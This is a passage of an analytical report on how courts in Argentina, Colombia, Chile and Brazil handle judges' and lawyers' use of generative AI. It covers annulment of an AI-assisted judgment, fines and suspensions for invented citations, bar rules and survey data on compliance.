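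The court argued the general rule well but applied it to this case very briefly. It did not discuss the missing citations, which affect the written reasons and not just how the judge produced them, or the false statement that the prosecution had played the footage. Because the court insists on reviewing what the judge wrote, it had good reason to consider both before finding that nobody had suffered harm.

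The high court returned the case to the appeals court and ordered a panel of different judges to decide the defence's original objections. The panel must follow the high court's view on nullity and AI. It can still find that the evidence was invalid or too weak to convict, but it cannot annul the judgment just because it doesn't know how Richeri wrote it. It is unclear whether the panel had ruled by December 2026.

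### What happened to the judge

Richeri remained a judge. *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso* (Guajardo, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 Richeri gave a man in Lago Puelo a suspended three-year sentence for sexual abuse and attached a letter explaining the decision to the child.

He also won a disciplinary case on 19 November 2026, when the judicial council found no misconduct or lesser fault and shelved the complaint. AI does not seem to have been part of the case. According to Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026), three lawyers had accused him of selling litigation courses online, misusing public property, attacking his superiors on social media, failing to withdraw from a case and abusing his disciplinary powers.

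The council's decision should not be read as clearing him over the robbery judgment. The appeals court had referred that matter to the high court, and it is unclear what the high court did with it. The high court's March ruling left discipline possible, since it described compliance with the directives as a duty of the judge's office. If no disciplinary decision follows, though, that duty will not have been visibly enforced in the province's best-documented breach.

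### Other courts and other remedies

Colombia's Supreme Court chose a remedy short of annulment. In the case, described in El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*, a criminal court had uploaded a signed text that looked like a judgment. It transcribed testimony, analysed the law and reached express conclusions about the defendant's guilt. The defence asked for the court's removal, arguing that it had prejudged the case. The criminal court replied that someone had uploaded the file by mistake and that it was not a final decision.

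The Supreme Court found signs that generative AI had helped structure the analysis of the evidence, and warned that such tools cannot take over judicial functions. But it intervened because the text's existence raised reasonable doubts about the trial court's impartiality, which would have arisen even if a clerk had written every word. The Supreme Court sent the case to another judge but did not invalidate the trial proceedings so far. Witnesses may therefore not have to testify again, although the new judge may have to assess evidence that someone else heard.

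A criminal appeals court in Morón, in Argentina's Buenos Aires province, applied a test much like that of Chubut's high court to an appeal that a lawyer had used generative AI to write. The lawyer had left fragments of the exchange with the AI in the file. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported on 25 August that the court held that AI use is not a separate ground of nullity, and that the consequences depend on whether the objections in the appeal are good enough to be considered and whether anyone suffered harm.

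Before voting, Estefanía looked for precedents. The Argentine ones she found concerned lawyers who had cited non-existent rulings. Abroad, she found a United States federal judge, Julien Xavier Neals, who had to replace a securities decision that contained non-existent precedents. That defect was easier to deal with than the one in Esquel because anyone could look up the cited cases and find that they did not exist.

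The CNJ opened a disciplinary investigation into a Brazilian judge who had signed a clerk's draft containing case law invented by ChatGPT. The investigation suggests that judges may have to answer for failing to check text that someone else produced with AI. The outcome is confidential, so it gives other judges little guidance, and discipline would not in itself give the losing party a new judgment.

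### Should AI use alone void a judgment?

Very few people in this debate defend the simplest rule, that any use of AI voids a judgment. Zacchino rejected it even though he voted to annul. The two Chubut courts disagreed about what should follow when a judge has used AI on an important point and nobody can find out how. The appeals court counted the uncertainty against the judgment, while the high court required proof of actual harm.

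There is a practical argument for the appeals court's position. Only the judge knows what he typed and what the chatbot answered, so a defendant who has to prove that the chatbot made the decision will nearly always fail, even if it did. It seems unfair to put that burden on the defendant when the judge could have removed the doubt with two sentences in the judgment. The argument is strongest in criminal cases, where someone may go to prison on the basis of the disputed text.

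But judges have long signed text that other people wrote. Giammalva Bonfigli points out that clerks in busy courts often draft decisions for judges to review, and nobody seriously claims this violates the right to a lawfully appointed judge. He considers three differences between a clerk and a chatbot: a clerk is an identifiable official bound by confidentiality and subject to discipline, knows the file, and works under the judge's supervision. He finds none of them decisive, because clerks make mistakes too, some judges sign drafts without reading them, and a careful judge can check a chatbot's output. Together, though, these safeguards make it possible to find out whether the judge was in control, and a private chatbot account has nothing similar.

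He therefore proposes asking whether anyone can verify that the judge critically reviewed the text, whoever or whatever wrote it. This is a better question than who typed the words, but he goes too far when he treats the leftover line as proof that Richeri exercised no critical control. The line proves only that Richeri did not proofread it, since he could have challenged the chatbot's output paragraph by paragraph and then pasted the result carelessly.

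A court could also ask whether a judgment's reasons are still complete without the AI text. The Cartagena judgment that led to Colombia's ruling T-323 passes this test, because its reasons were complete without ChatGPT's answers. The Esquel judgment would be in real doubt, because without section IV it would not answer the defence's objections to the two most important pieces of evidence. The test would spare judgments in which AI corrected the grammar of a passage, provided that courts did not count the corrected passage as AI text.

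Even so, failing that test should not lead straight to a new trial. Section IV does give reasons, and an appeals court can judge whether they are right. It could also ask the judge for an explanation first, as Colombia's Constitutional Court did when it ordered a sworn statement from the Cartagena judge. The Esquel court annulled the judgment without reporting any such request. A judge's account is weak evidence, but asking for one might have produced the original draft or the instructions to the chatbot. Such inquiries are now difficult in Chubut because the high court considers deliberation secret.

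On balance, use of AI should void a judgment if it replaced the judge's reasoning or left a point that affected the outcome with a false reason or none. If it did neither, discipline is the better response to a breach of the rules. This approach is close to the high court's rule, but only if appeals courts examine the written reasons more closely than the high court did in March.

### What a second trial costs

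If AI use alone voided a ruling, a very large number of cases could be affected. BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026) reports that the administrative courts in Río Negro, which borders Chubut, used AI assistance for 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings (79%) in the first half of 2026. The losing party in each of those cases would have a ground for challenging the ruling. Limiting the rule to undisclosed use might not reduce that number much, since Río Negro's protocol does not require judges to tell the parties when they use AI.

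Victims bear much of the burden when a criminal court has to start again. One of the two victims of the Esquel robbery attended the appeal hearing in September 2025, almost two years after the crime. A new trial would have meant testifying again about the same morning. Witnesses also forget details during the delay, and a guilty defendant may go free for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

A second trial gives the defendant another chance of acquittal and cannot bring a heavier sentence, but it also means more months under accusation and perhaps more legal fees. The lawyer for the man in Esquel had requested an acquittal or, failing that, a lighter penalty, not a retrial. After the high court's reversal, the man had neither an acquittal nor a retrial. More than nine months after his conviction, no appeals court had answered his original objections to the evidence.

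The high court's rule does less harm overall, but the people it harms don't know it. If a chatbot misread the evidence and the judge adopted its mistake in a well-written paragraph, the defendant has to find the error in the text itself. A defendant with an overworked lawyer may miss it, while one with a good lawyer and access to the full record may find it, as Zacchino did when he noticed the claim about the footage.

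### Why undisclosed use is hard to detect

The parties see only the finished judgment. When a judge uses a private AI account, the court has no record of the conversation, and the judge can delete it. Internal logs like those Brazil requires do not cover these conversations.

This leaves mistakes as the main source of evidence. Giammalva Bonfigli observes that looking for traces catches only careless judges. A judge who delegates a whole decision and then deletes the chatbot's remarks will attract less suspicion than one who asks for help with style and forgets to delete a line.

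Invented citations are the other common clue to AI use, since readers can look them up. Richeri's section had none to check because the tool had supplied it "without citations". A judge who wanted to hide AI use, or simply wanted a shorter text, could also ask for text without citations, which would remove the easiest test. The requirement to give reasons limits this tactic only if appeals courts object when an argument that needs authority cites none.

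Rules that void judgments over leftover AI text may also encourage judges to delete that text. The high court's approach reduces this incentive but gives judges no reason to disclose their AI use.

Giammalva Bonfigli proposes making control part of the court's routine. Judges would record the tool they used, their questions and its answers, and verify the content, especially citations. They would anonymise data before using an outside tool, tell the parties that they had used AI, and sign a declaration that they had reviewed the text and adopted it as their own reasoning. He accepts that a dishonest judge could still evade these duties and that the declaration would not prove that any review took place.

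The declaration could still make discipline easier. An investigator who suspects delegation now has to work out what happened in the judge's mind. If the judge had signed a statement about how he used AI and a chat history later contradicted it, the investigator would only have to prove that the statement was false.

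## Penalties for lawyers who file invented citations

Courts in Colombia, Chile and Argentina have punished or reported lawyers for invented citations without any law on AI. They apply lawyers' existing duties to act in good faith, be candid with the court and prepare cases with care. A breach can lead to a warning, an order to pay costs, a fine for bad-faith litigation or a referral to the body that disciplines lawyers. Because these duties concern what the lawyer filed, a court does not have to prove that a chatbot wrote it.

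### From detection to penalty

A case usually starts when someone looks up a citation and cannot find it. In Colombia's best-known case, the court found the problem itself, while in Chile the opposing party reported it. Such a search is fairly conclusive because a high court's rulings should be in its official database.

Software that claims to recognise AI writing is much less reliable. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Supreme Court of Colombia rejects cassation appeal flagged as AI-written* (2026) reports that a legal expert ran the court's own ruling through the detector that had flagged the appeal, and it rated 93% of the ruling as AI-generated. A short item in a cryptocurrency outlet is weak evidence of what happened. Even so, courts have good reason to prefer the database, because a search shows whether a lawyer cited something false, while a detector can at most suggest that the lawyer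 used AI, which is usually lawful.

The court should then let the lawyer respond before it imposes a penalty. The lawyers in the Colombian and Chilean cases blamed transcription errors, and neither court accepted the excuse. The response can still change the outcome, since a lawyer who immediately withdraws the false citations is in a much better position than one who defends them or adds more.

Finally, the judge chooses a measure. Judges can often impose fines and costs themselves, but in many places only a disciplinary body can suspend a lawyer, so a judge who wants a suspension has to refer the case there.

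### Ten rulings missing from the database

The fullest account of such a case is in *AC739-2026*, an order of the Corte Suprema de Justicia de Colombia dated 13 February 2026 and signed by Judge Martha Patricia Guzmán Álvarez. A lawyer had challenged a June 2025 judgment of the Superior Tribunal of Villavicencio by filing an extraordinary request for review, which can reopen a final judgment on a few grounds listed in the procedural code.

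The lawyer cited six Supreme Court rulings that do not exist. He relied on paragraphs 5 and 7 of article 250 of the code, but article 250 has no numbered paragraphs and deals with documentary evidence. He also cited two real Constitutional Court rulings, one about sewerage and one about police discipline and data rights, but neither contains the arguments he attributed to it.

On 4 November 2025, the court told the lawyer that it could not find the rulings he had cited in official sources and that he might face penalties for bad faith. It gave him three days to explain and emailed him the decision. He answered that the references came from a transcription error in a table of precedents and that he had not meant to mislead anyone.

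The lawyer's corrected filing cited four new rulings, with case numbers, dates, reporting judges and quotations, under a heading that said they could be verified in the court's records office. The court asked that office to check, and it found no record of any of the ten rulings he had cited. He had also replaced article 250 with the correct article, 355, but misstated its grounds for review. On 15 December, after seeing the office's report, he wrote that the errors possibly came from an AI program he used to speed up his work.

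### When carelessness counts as bad faith

Article 79 of Colombia's general procedural code presumes bad faith when someone makes "deliberately inexact" quotations. Guzmán had no proof that this lawyer intended to deceive the court, so she used two other routes.

Guzmán's first ground for finding bad faith was gross negligence. She read the list in article 79 as a set of examples, so she could also treat the failure to make a basic check as bad faith. Her second ground was the article's presumption of bad faith when an appeal manifestly lacks a legal basis. Once she removed the invented rulings and corrected the misquoted articles, nothing in the code supported the request.

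The second route is legally stronger because it would apply equally to a hopeless appeal that a lawyer had written by hand. The first, which relies on negligence, is easier to contest because the legislature chose the word "deliberately" for false quotations, and courts normally interpret penalties narrowly. This difference will matter when a lawyer adds two invented rulings to an otherwise sound appeal, because only the first route will then be available.

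Much of the order defends that route. Guzmán argued that a lawyer who cites a ruling asserts that it exists, and that good faith requires some basis for the assertion. Checking is quick and free in the official databases, while an invented source can lead a judge to decide wrongly. Opponents and judges also need to be able to trust citations, or they would have to look up every one. Colombian law already requires lawyers to be loyal and diligent. A legal argument also has no authority without a real source.

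Lawyers must therefore verify that a source exists and that it contains what they attribute to it, including in a paraphrase. This duty does not require them to interpret the source correctly. This distinction is sensible, though a bad paraphrase can be hard to tell from a bold interpretation. Lawyers remain responsible even if an assistant, an intern or a chatbot wrote the text.

The Corte Suprema de Justicia de Colombia held that using AI raises the standard of care, because lawyers can be expected to know that these tools invent citations. Guzmán compared a lawyer who knows this and still doesn't check to someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth. She used the comparison to show how serious the negligence was, and expressly declined to presume from it that the lawyer intended to deceive.

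### Why the court did not punish the client

Guzmán also considered whether a court should refuse to process a filing because it contains invented citations. Her chamber had already annulled a ruling by the Superior Tribunal of Sincelejo. The tribunal had ended a debt-enforcement case using quotations that do not appear in the two real rulings it cited.

She decided that filings should be treated differently from judicial decisions. A decision is valid only if it has genuine reasons, whereas a filing is a request, and judges must find the applicable law whatever the parties cite. Refusing to process a filing because of a false citation would mainly hurt the client, who usually cannot check the lawyer's references, and no Colombian statute provides for such a refusal. The court should therefore ignore the false source and ask whether any real law supports the request.

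This client still lost because the filing had formal defects and its complaints, such as the refusal to hear a witness, did not fit any ground for review. The rule protects clients only if they have a good case without the false citations their lawyers added.

### How the court set the fine

Article 81 of the code requires a lawyer who litigates in bad faith to pay a fine of 10 to 50 monthly minimum wages. It also provides for costs and compensation for any damage. Guzmán set the fine at 15 minimum wages, payable to a fund for modernising the courts. The client would have been jointly liable only if proven to have acted in bad faith too.

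The judge set the fine near the bottom of the range because the court had not previously warned lawyers about generative AI in filings. She went above the minimum because the lawyer had added four more invented citations after an express warning. She wrote that future offenders could face a considerably more severe response. El Cronista describes the order as the first in Colombia to punish a professional expressly for irresponsible AI use in a court case.

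The order's summary lists four factors for later cases:

- the number of false citations and their share of the total;
- how far the attributed content departs from the real source;
- whether the argument depended on the false citations;
- whether the lawyer corrected them promptly or persisted.

Guzmán also sent the file to Bogotá's judicial discipline commission. The lawyers' disciplinary code, Law 1123 of 2007, makes it an offence to use "inexact, non-existent or decontextualised" citations that could mislead a judge, so Colombia had a rule against invented citations fifteen years before ChatGPT. It is unclear whether the commission had reached a decision by December 2026.

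The court also used AI in writing the order. In a footnote, it disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the summary, described the instruction it gave the model, and stated that it had supplied an anonymised text and checked the result. It cited the judicial council's Agreement PCSJA24-12243 as the source of its duty to disclose.

### Chile's one-month suspension

On 22 April 2026, the Corte Suprema de Chile (2026) suspended a lawyer for a month and fined her five monthly tax units, an inflation-adjusted amount that Chilean law uses for fines. Chilevisión's *Inédito fallo* gives the fine as 357,530 pesos. The other side had questioned three quotations in her appeal that were attributed to legal scholars, one to Juan Andrés Orrego Acuña and two to Jean Pierre Matus. She replied that the text might contain transcription errors but that she had not intended to mislead the court.

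The court relied on the duty of good faith in Law 20,886, which also obliges judges to prevent, correct and punish breaches of that duty. It held that good faith in a case like this means checking the information one gives the court. The order does not mention AI. Chilevisión attributes the quotations to AI, which is plausible, but the court's reasoning would also cover a lawyer who had copied them from an unreliable website.

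Matus was one of the five judges. Two of the others wanted only the suspension and two wanted only the fine, so each measure had three votes, but only Matus recorded no objection to imposing both. He was better placed than anyone to know whether he had written the quoted words, which is a good reason to treat him as a possible witness rather than a judge. The penalty may well have been fair, but it would have been easier to defend if a different panel had imposed it.

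A Chilean court had been more lenient a year earlier. A lawyer filed false AI-generated case law, and the opposing side requested disciplinary measures on the same ground of good faith, but the court imposed none (Semanario Local, 2025).

### Argentina's warnings and a referral

The main Argentine argument for leniency is in the Cámara de Apelación de Morón's *ACEVEDO GERARDO GABRIEL C/ CACERES MARECO WILLIAN ARSENIO Y AGROSALTA*, a decision of 15 September 2025 in a car accident case. The claimant's lawyer had based nearly the whole appeal on a ruling called "Barrios", supposedly from the same court. Judge Gabriel Quadri searched for it by name and by case number and found nothing. A well-known "Barrios" ruling comes from the provincial high court and involves different parties. The supposed ruling also used an interest rate that courts in the district do not normally apply. Quadri also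 could not find two other rulings cited in the appeal.

He thought AI was the probable cause but could not be certain. He gave four reasons for not punishing the lawyer:

1. The conduct did not fit the provincial code's provisions on reckless or malicious litigation, or another article on sanctions.
2. Judges should be restrictive when they impose penalties.
3. At most, the lawyer had made an error with a new and disruptive technology.
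4. Argentine courts should not copy penalties from countries where precedent carries a different weight.

The second reason points to the weakness in Colombia's negligence route. The third was reasonable in 2025 but gets weaker as warnings accumulate. The fourth does not help much here because the lawyer had based almost the entire appeal on precedent.

With the other judge's agreement, Quadri told the lawyer about the problem and the need to check every source. He also asked the local bar association to consider reminding its members to do the same, but he did not request disciplinary proceedings. He preferred what he called an empathetic and collaborative approach, and cited Judge Puccinelli's earlier ruling in "Giacomino" as his model.

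The client did worse than the lawyer because the Cámara de Apelación de Morón declared the appeal abandoned and ordered the claimant to pay the costs. The court's ground was that the appeal lacked a reasoned criticism of the first judgment, not that it contained false citations, so a Colombian court might have reached a similar result. But a lenient measure against the lawyer may leave the client with the only financial loss.

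By September 2026, some Argentine judges were less patient. *Abogado confió en la IA, citó fallos inventados y fue descubierto* (Lazo, 2026) reports on a labour appeal in which Judge Andrea García Vior found two non-existent precedents. Her colleagues went further and sent the matter to the disciplinary tribunal. Lazo writes that they objected to the thoughtless use of AI and the failure to check its output. The article describes AI as the presumed source of the precedents and the lawyer as solely responsible for the truth of what he filed.

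A referral leaves the question of guilt to the disciplinary tribunal, which still has to hear the lawyer and may decide that a warning is enough. The advantage of a referral over an immediate fine is that the tribunal can look at the lawyer's whole record, including whether he has filed invented citations before.

### Who pays in Brazil

The Blavatnik School of Government notes that Brazilian courts have also dealt with fabricated citations in filings. Under article 81 of the code of civil procedure, the fine for bad-faith litigation must be more than 1% and less than 10% of the adjusted value of the case, or between 500 and 5,000 reais in a dispute over 50,000 reais. The fine for the same false citation can be a hundred times larger in a large commercial case than in a small consumer claim.

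The client pays the fine to the opposing party. Under the usual interpretation, which the Superior Court of Justice has followed, a judge cannot make the lawyer pay it in the same case, because the lawyers' statute, Law 8,906 of 1994, requires a separate action to establish the lawyer's liability. A client who never used AI may therefore have to pay the fine and then try to recover the money from the lawyer.

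Making the client pay is partly justified, because the client chose the lawyer and the opponent deserves compensation for the wasted time. But it is a poor way to discourage careless research. Colombia's rule fines the lawyer, who could have prevented the error, and fines the client as well only if the client shares the blame.

### What bar associations ask of lawyers

Brazil's bar association, the OAB, issued Recommendation 1/2024 on generative AI in November 2024. The OAB asks lawyers to review AI output, protect client confidentiality when entering data, and tell clients in advance and in writing that they intend to use AI. The request to notify clients goes further than most court rules in the region, which focus on what the judge and the parties should know.

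The OAB's recommendation sets no penalty. Law 8,906 does, but its offences only partly cover invented citations. One is distorting the content of a statute, a scholarly work or a ruling in order to confuse an opponent or deceive a judge. A lawyer who believed the chatbot would have a defence, because the offence requires intent to confuse or deceive. Another is making repeated errors that show professional incompetence, which could include habitually filing unchecked citations. The lawyer can be suspended until they pass a new examination. A first honest mistake may fall under neither offence and go unpunished.

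The Buenos Aires City bar's July 2025 guide is also non-binding. The enforceable duties are in Law 23,187, which governs lawyers in the city. A court or disciplinary tribunal can apply the law's duties of loyalty, honesty and good faith to unchecked citations, and a lawyer might breach the duty of professional secrecy by pasting a client's file into a chatbot. The law does not specifically require lawyers to tell clients about AI. Penalties range from a reprimand to removal from the register, and include fines and suspension for up to a year.

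A bar's power depends on whether lawyers have to belong to it. Membership is mandatory in Brazil and Buenos Aires but voluntary in Mexico, where an association can warn its members but cannot stop anyone from practising. *Advierten riesgos del uso de inteligencia artificial en demandas y procesos judiciales* (Castillo Vázquez, 2026) reports such a warning from Armando Ledesma Borja of the Mexican College of Doctors of Law. He considers AI a risk when it replaces a lawyer's reasoning in drafting claims or reading case files, which he calls "cognitive delegation". As of December 2026, there is no confirmed case of a Mexican lawyer being penalised for invented citations.

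*In re* (2026), dated 21 April, is a conduct case against two lawyers before Puerto Rico's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo de Puerto Rico. It concerns lawyers' professional duty to be technologically competent and diligent, which includes validating content that generative AI tools produce.

### Do penalties vary too much?

Lawyers who did roughly the same thing have faced very different consequences.

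| Case | False material | Measures against the lawyer | Known cost to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, early 2025 | AI-generated case law | None | – |
| Santa Fe, Argentina, August 2025 | Non-existent case law | Admonishment; report to the bar | – |
| Morón, Argentina, September 2025 | Three rulings the court could not find | Notice of the duty to check | Lost the appeal and paid costs |
| Colombia, February 2026 | Ten invented rulings, plus misquoted law | 15 minimum wages; disciplinary referral | Lost the request for review |
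| Chile, April 2026 | Three scholarly quotations | One-month suspension; five tax units | – |
| Argentine labour appeal, September 2026 | Two non-existent precedents | Disciplinary referral | – |

The number of invented citations does not explain the differences in penalties. A Chilean lawyer was suspended from practice for a month over three invented quotations, while a Colombian lawyer who cited ten invented rulings could keep working at least until the disciplinary commission decided.

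The penalties differ partly because these courts apply different laws. Guzmán could impose fines only within a fixed range and could not suspend anyone, while Chile's Supreme Court can both fine and suspend lawyers. The lawyers also behaved differently after they were caught. A court that considers only the number of false citations would punish a lawyer who apologises and corrects the filing as heavily as one who replaces the invented citations with new invented ones.

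Timing also matters, because a lawyer could more credibly claim surprise at a chatbot's mistake in early 2025 than in late 2026. Guzmán gave the Colombian lawyer some credit for this and warned that others should not expect the same.

These replies do not explain the disagreements within a single country. The two Chilean courts considered the same duty of good faith and reached opposite results, and even the judges who agreed to punish the second lawyer disagreed on the penalty. A lawyer in Chile could not have predicted whether an invented citation would go unpunished or lead to a suspension.

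The four factors in Colombia's order would be a good starting point for more consistent penalties. A court could warn a lawyer who immediately corrected a single invented citation on a minor point, fine a lawyer whose main argument relied on invented citations, and refer anyone who persisted after a warning. It could still depart from these penalties but would have to explain why a case deserved a harsher or lighter one. A fixed fine per citation would be more predictable but would punish a wrong reference number as severely as a fabricated precedent.

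### Do judges who make the same error face less?

The complaint about unequal treatment is hard to dismiss. When the Sincelejo tribunal attributed invented passages to real rulings, the Supreme Court annulled the tribunal's decision and reminded judges to verify their sources. Guzmán's account of that case mentions no fine or disciplinary referral, while the lawyer who appeared before her received both.

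A Brazilian judge signed a clerk's draft containing case law invented by ChatGPT. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the defendant was wrongly convicted as a result, but the outcome for the judge is confidential. In 2025, an inspectorate began investigating another Brazilian judge, whose monthly output had reportedly risen from about 80 decisions to 969. It found decisions that lacked reasoning and cited non-existent precedents.

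Invented citations in a filing have no legal effect unless a judge believes them, but a judgment that relies on them has legal effect until a higher court annuls it. Annulment arguably deals with that harm, though it carries no personal penalty for the judge.

It is safer for a separate disciplinary body to punish judges than for an appeals court to fine them. Bad-faith fines are meant to control the people litigating a case, and lower judges might rule less independently if an appeals court could fine them for their reasoning. Lawyers' cases also go to disciplinary bodies, so using a different procedure for judges need not mean treating them more leniently.

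Courts have to use that procedure, though. When a court finds an invented citation in a judgment, it could send the file to the disciplinary body as routinely as Guzmán sent the lawyer's file. That body could decide whether the judge was careless or a clerk misled her, then publish the result without naming her. Lawyers could then see whether judges are held accountable for the same mistake, which they cannot see in the Brazilian case because it is confidential.

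## Evidence on whether the rules are followed

There is no reliable figure for how many Latin American judges and lawyers follow the rules on generative AI. Most of the data show how many people use it, how useful they find it, or what courts report about their own systems. Surveys from Colombia describe use in detail, but court staff answered them before the country had any rules on the subject.

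### Colombian court staff in 2024

Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025), in *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, analysed three online surveys from February to July 2024. Participants in a 50-hour AI course run by the Universidad de los Andes and the judiciary's training school answered the first two, 1,391 of them at the start of the course and 824 at the end. Colombia's judicial council ran the third survey in July and received 3,152 replies, from more than 8% of the judiciary's staff. Roughly a third of the respondents in each survey were judges or magistrates, and the rest had other jobs in the courts.

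Most respondents did not use AI at work. In the council's survey, 29% had used an AI tool to make their work easier or faster. At the start of the course, 26% of participants had used generative AI for work, but only 7% used it daily or weekly.

ChatGPT was the most popular tool in the council's survey, with 38% of selections, ahead of Microsoft's Copilot (20%) and Google's Gemini (11%). Each person could select several tools, so these percentages are not shares of users.

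The answers about tasks are more worrying. Among course participants who said what they used chatbots for, about 59% looked up case law and around half looked up legislation. Chatbots are prone to invent citations in these tasks. About one in ten used them to draft substantive text, such as legal arguments for a ruling. In the council's survey, the figure was 18%.

In that survey, 18% also used AI to check whether information was accurate. Someone who does this may believe they have verified a citation, but a verification duty requires them to open the original source.

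At the start of the course, 79% of participants who said how they accessed AI used free versions, compared with 42% in the council's survey. Gutiérrez and Peralta suggest that the council's pilot distribution of Copilot licences may explain part of the gap. The council later told staff, in its December 2024 Agreement, to avoid free versions of general chatbots. A repeat survey could show whether staff followed this instruction.

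### What changed after the course

| Answer | Start of course | End of course |
|---|---|---|
| Had used generative AI for work | 26% | 44% |
| Had never used generative AI | 52% | 26% |
| Used free versions of AI tools | 79% | 85% |
| Saw possible negative effects of generative AI in the courts | 77% | 89% |
| Wanted mandatory rules on chatbots for judicial officials | 75% | 88% |
| Wanted mandatory rules on chatbots for lawyers | 76% | 87% |

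The course may have encouraged people to try generative AI, but the figures do not prove it. The percentages imply that about 367 people used it for work at the start and about 361 at the end. The share rose because 567 fewer people answered the second time. It is unlikely that nearly all the missing respondents were non-users, but Gutiérrez and Peralta could not rule it out because they could not match each person's two sets of answers. They also had no control group, and they acknowledge both limits.

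They also write that daily use of any AI, generative or not, rose from 5% to 17%, but the 17% looks wrong. The answers add up to their total for work use only if 17% is the share who used AI outside work. Daily use would then be about 7%.

The participants may also differ from the rest of the judiciary. They volunteered for a long course on AI, so they were probably more interested in it than their colleagues. They needed at least three years of continuous service and a clean disciplinary record. The council's survey reached more people, but they too chose whether to answer. Its reported 1.67% margin of error would be meaningful only for a random sample.

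The course taught the limits of chatbots, yet the share of users who looked up case law with them stayed at about 59%. Gutiérrez and Peralta conclude that training alone cannot ensure responsible use. This conclusion is reasonable, but the surveys did not measure whether participants started checking the results more carefully.

The demand for mandatory rules runs contrary to the assumption, which people often make, that judges would resist them. The council's own survey asked only whether it should adopt guidelines, and 92% said yes. But people who want a rule do not necessarily follow it. Gutiérrez and Peralta report that Colombian staff still disagree about how to meet the disclosure duty, including which uses they must declare, when and where. Until the council settles this, an auditor would struggle to decide whether some judgments comply.

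### The Argentine pilot

The University of Buenos Aires' AI laboratory, UBA-IALAB, and an association of provincial high courts tested generative AI in courts across Argentina and published preliminary results in March 2025. Judges, court secretaries, officials and administrative staff volunteered to try several versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as Copilot, on the kinds of work courts do, and used spreadsheets to record what happened. The organisers collected 1,007 spreadsheets covering 2,845 interactions, but did not report how many people took part.

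Drafting made up 31% of the interactions, followed by analysing information (17%) and searching for it (12%). The volunteers rated each result from 1 to 5 for quality and time saved.

| Tool | Time saved | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.30 | 3.78 |
| Copilot | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Gemini | 3.97 | 3.33 |
| Others | 4.02 | 3.79 |

The volunteers were clearly more impressed by the speed than by the quality. These are their opinions, and the published results do not include measured times from the pilot. The best-known figure, a fall from about 25 minutes to two and a half, comes from one of 29 earlier tests, in which staff used AI to identify the complaints in a constitutional appeal. It does not show the average time saved in the pilot. Some volunteers also said that the time saved depends on how much checking a task needs.

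UBA-IALAB reports that the volunteers found misread legal documents, weak answers to specialised questions and hallucinations. It does not count these errors, so the pilot cannot show how often an unchecked answer would have put a false statement into a ruling. Part of its analysis of the prompts is also hard to believe. For example, drafting prompts split exactly into thirds among judgments, interim measures and legal opinions, and several other categories split almost as evenly.

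The pilot mainly tested usefulness, but it also raises a compliance problem because most participants used free or personal accounts that their courts did not manage. UBA-IALAB adds that word processors and meeting software increasingly contain AI features that may start without a specific request, and argues that this could make duties to ask permission or disclose AI use obsolete. The argument goes too far where a judge asks a chatbot to draft her reasoning, but a clerk who accepts a suggested sentence in Microsoft Word may not realise there is anything to declare.

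### What Brazilian courts report about themselves

Brazil has the most detailed official data. In a 2024 survey by the CNJ, about half of the respondents had used or tried generative AI, but 79% of those users did so only sporadically. According to Gutiérrez and Peralta's summary of the results, 1,681 judges (a response rate of 9.1%) and 16,844 staff (6%) replied.

From 6 to 18 November 2025, the CNJ asked courts about their AI projects and controls. According to CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), 51 courts replied and 33 of them had AI systems in use. CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) covers 157 projects in 43 courts, 128 of which began in 2024 or 2025. The table compares the courts' answers with some of the duties in Resolution 615.

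| Duty | What the courts reported |
|---|---|
| Automatically record the use of generative AI in decisions | 16 courts did; 13 kept no specific record; 4 were developing one; 18 said the question did not apply |
| Register systems in the CNJ's Sinapses platform | 51 of 157 projects registered |
| Classify each system's risk | 115 of 157 projects classified |
| Assess the impact of high-risk systems | 6 high-risk projects; 2 projects of any risk level with an impact assessment |
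| Train users | 95 of the 119 projects to which the question applied offered full or partial training |

The CNJ emphasises that only 31.4% of the courts had an automatic record, but nearly half of the 33 courts that considered the question relevant had one. The other 18 answered that their AI was not generative, though their judges could still have been using private chatbots.

The courts considered 56 projects fully compliant with Resolution 615, were still adapting 40, and had not assessed the other 61. Existing systems had until mid-March 2026 to comply, so projects that fell short in November 2025 were not necessarily in breach. One court put a project in a "medium risk" category, which the resolution does not contain, so at least some staff had not yet understood the classification.

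Courts controlled private use less well. In 45.1% of the courts, judges and staff had no formal guidance on using generative AI personally, and only 29.4% had clear guidelines. About 12% of the courts reported that their AI ran on free personal accounts, and another 12% on paid ones.

All these answers are self-reported. IT staff filled in 78% of the questionnaires on courts' controls. They should know whether a court system keeps logs, but are less likely to know whether a judge pasted a sealed file into ChatGPT at home. A court also has some incentive to describe itself favourably to the council that supervises it. Even a log doesn't prove compliance, because it can show that a judge used AI on a ruling without showing that she read the result.

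### What the National AI Committee left unfinished

The National AI Committee was still building its monitoring in late 2025. CNJ's *Ata N. 2395889* (2025), the minutes of the committee's 7 November meeting, shows that members were following AI projects through the questionnaire, training through data from the judges' schools, and the use of Sinapses. They noted that few courts were using Sinapses properly and asked for a technical diagnosis and corrective measures.

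The committee had agreed that it needed a plan for continuous monitoring, but it did not yet have one. The plan was to cover ethical governance, quality measures and how well each court was equipped to manage AI. The committee also had not finished its guidance on prompts or its internal rules. It has had internal rules since April 2026, but it is unclear whether it has completed the monitoring plan or the prompt guidance.

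Members considered linking the monitoring to the CNJ's IT governance index and to the prize the CNJ awards to courts. This could persuade more courts to register their systems, but it would also reward them for reporting good results. The minutes record no plan to check the citations in a sample of judgments, which would test more directly whether judges follow the verification duty.

The committee also decided that its proposed training course would be a non-binding guide for the schools. It considered it too early to share court AI tools with lawyers because the courts first needed a secure environment.

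### Use among lawyers and the pressure of caseloads

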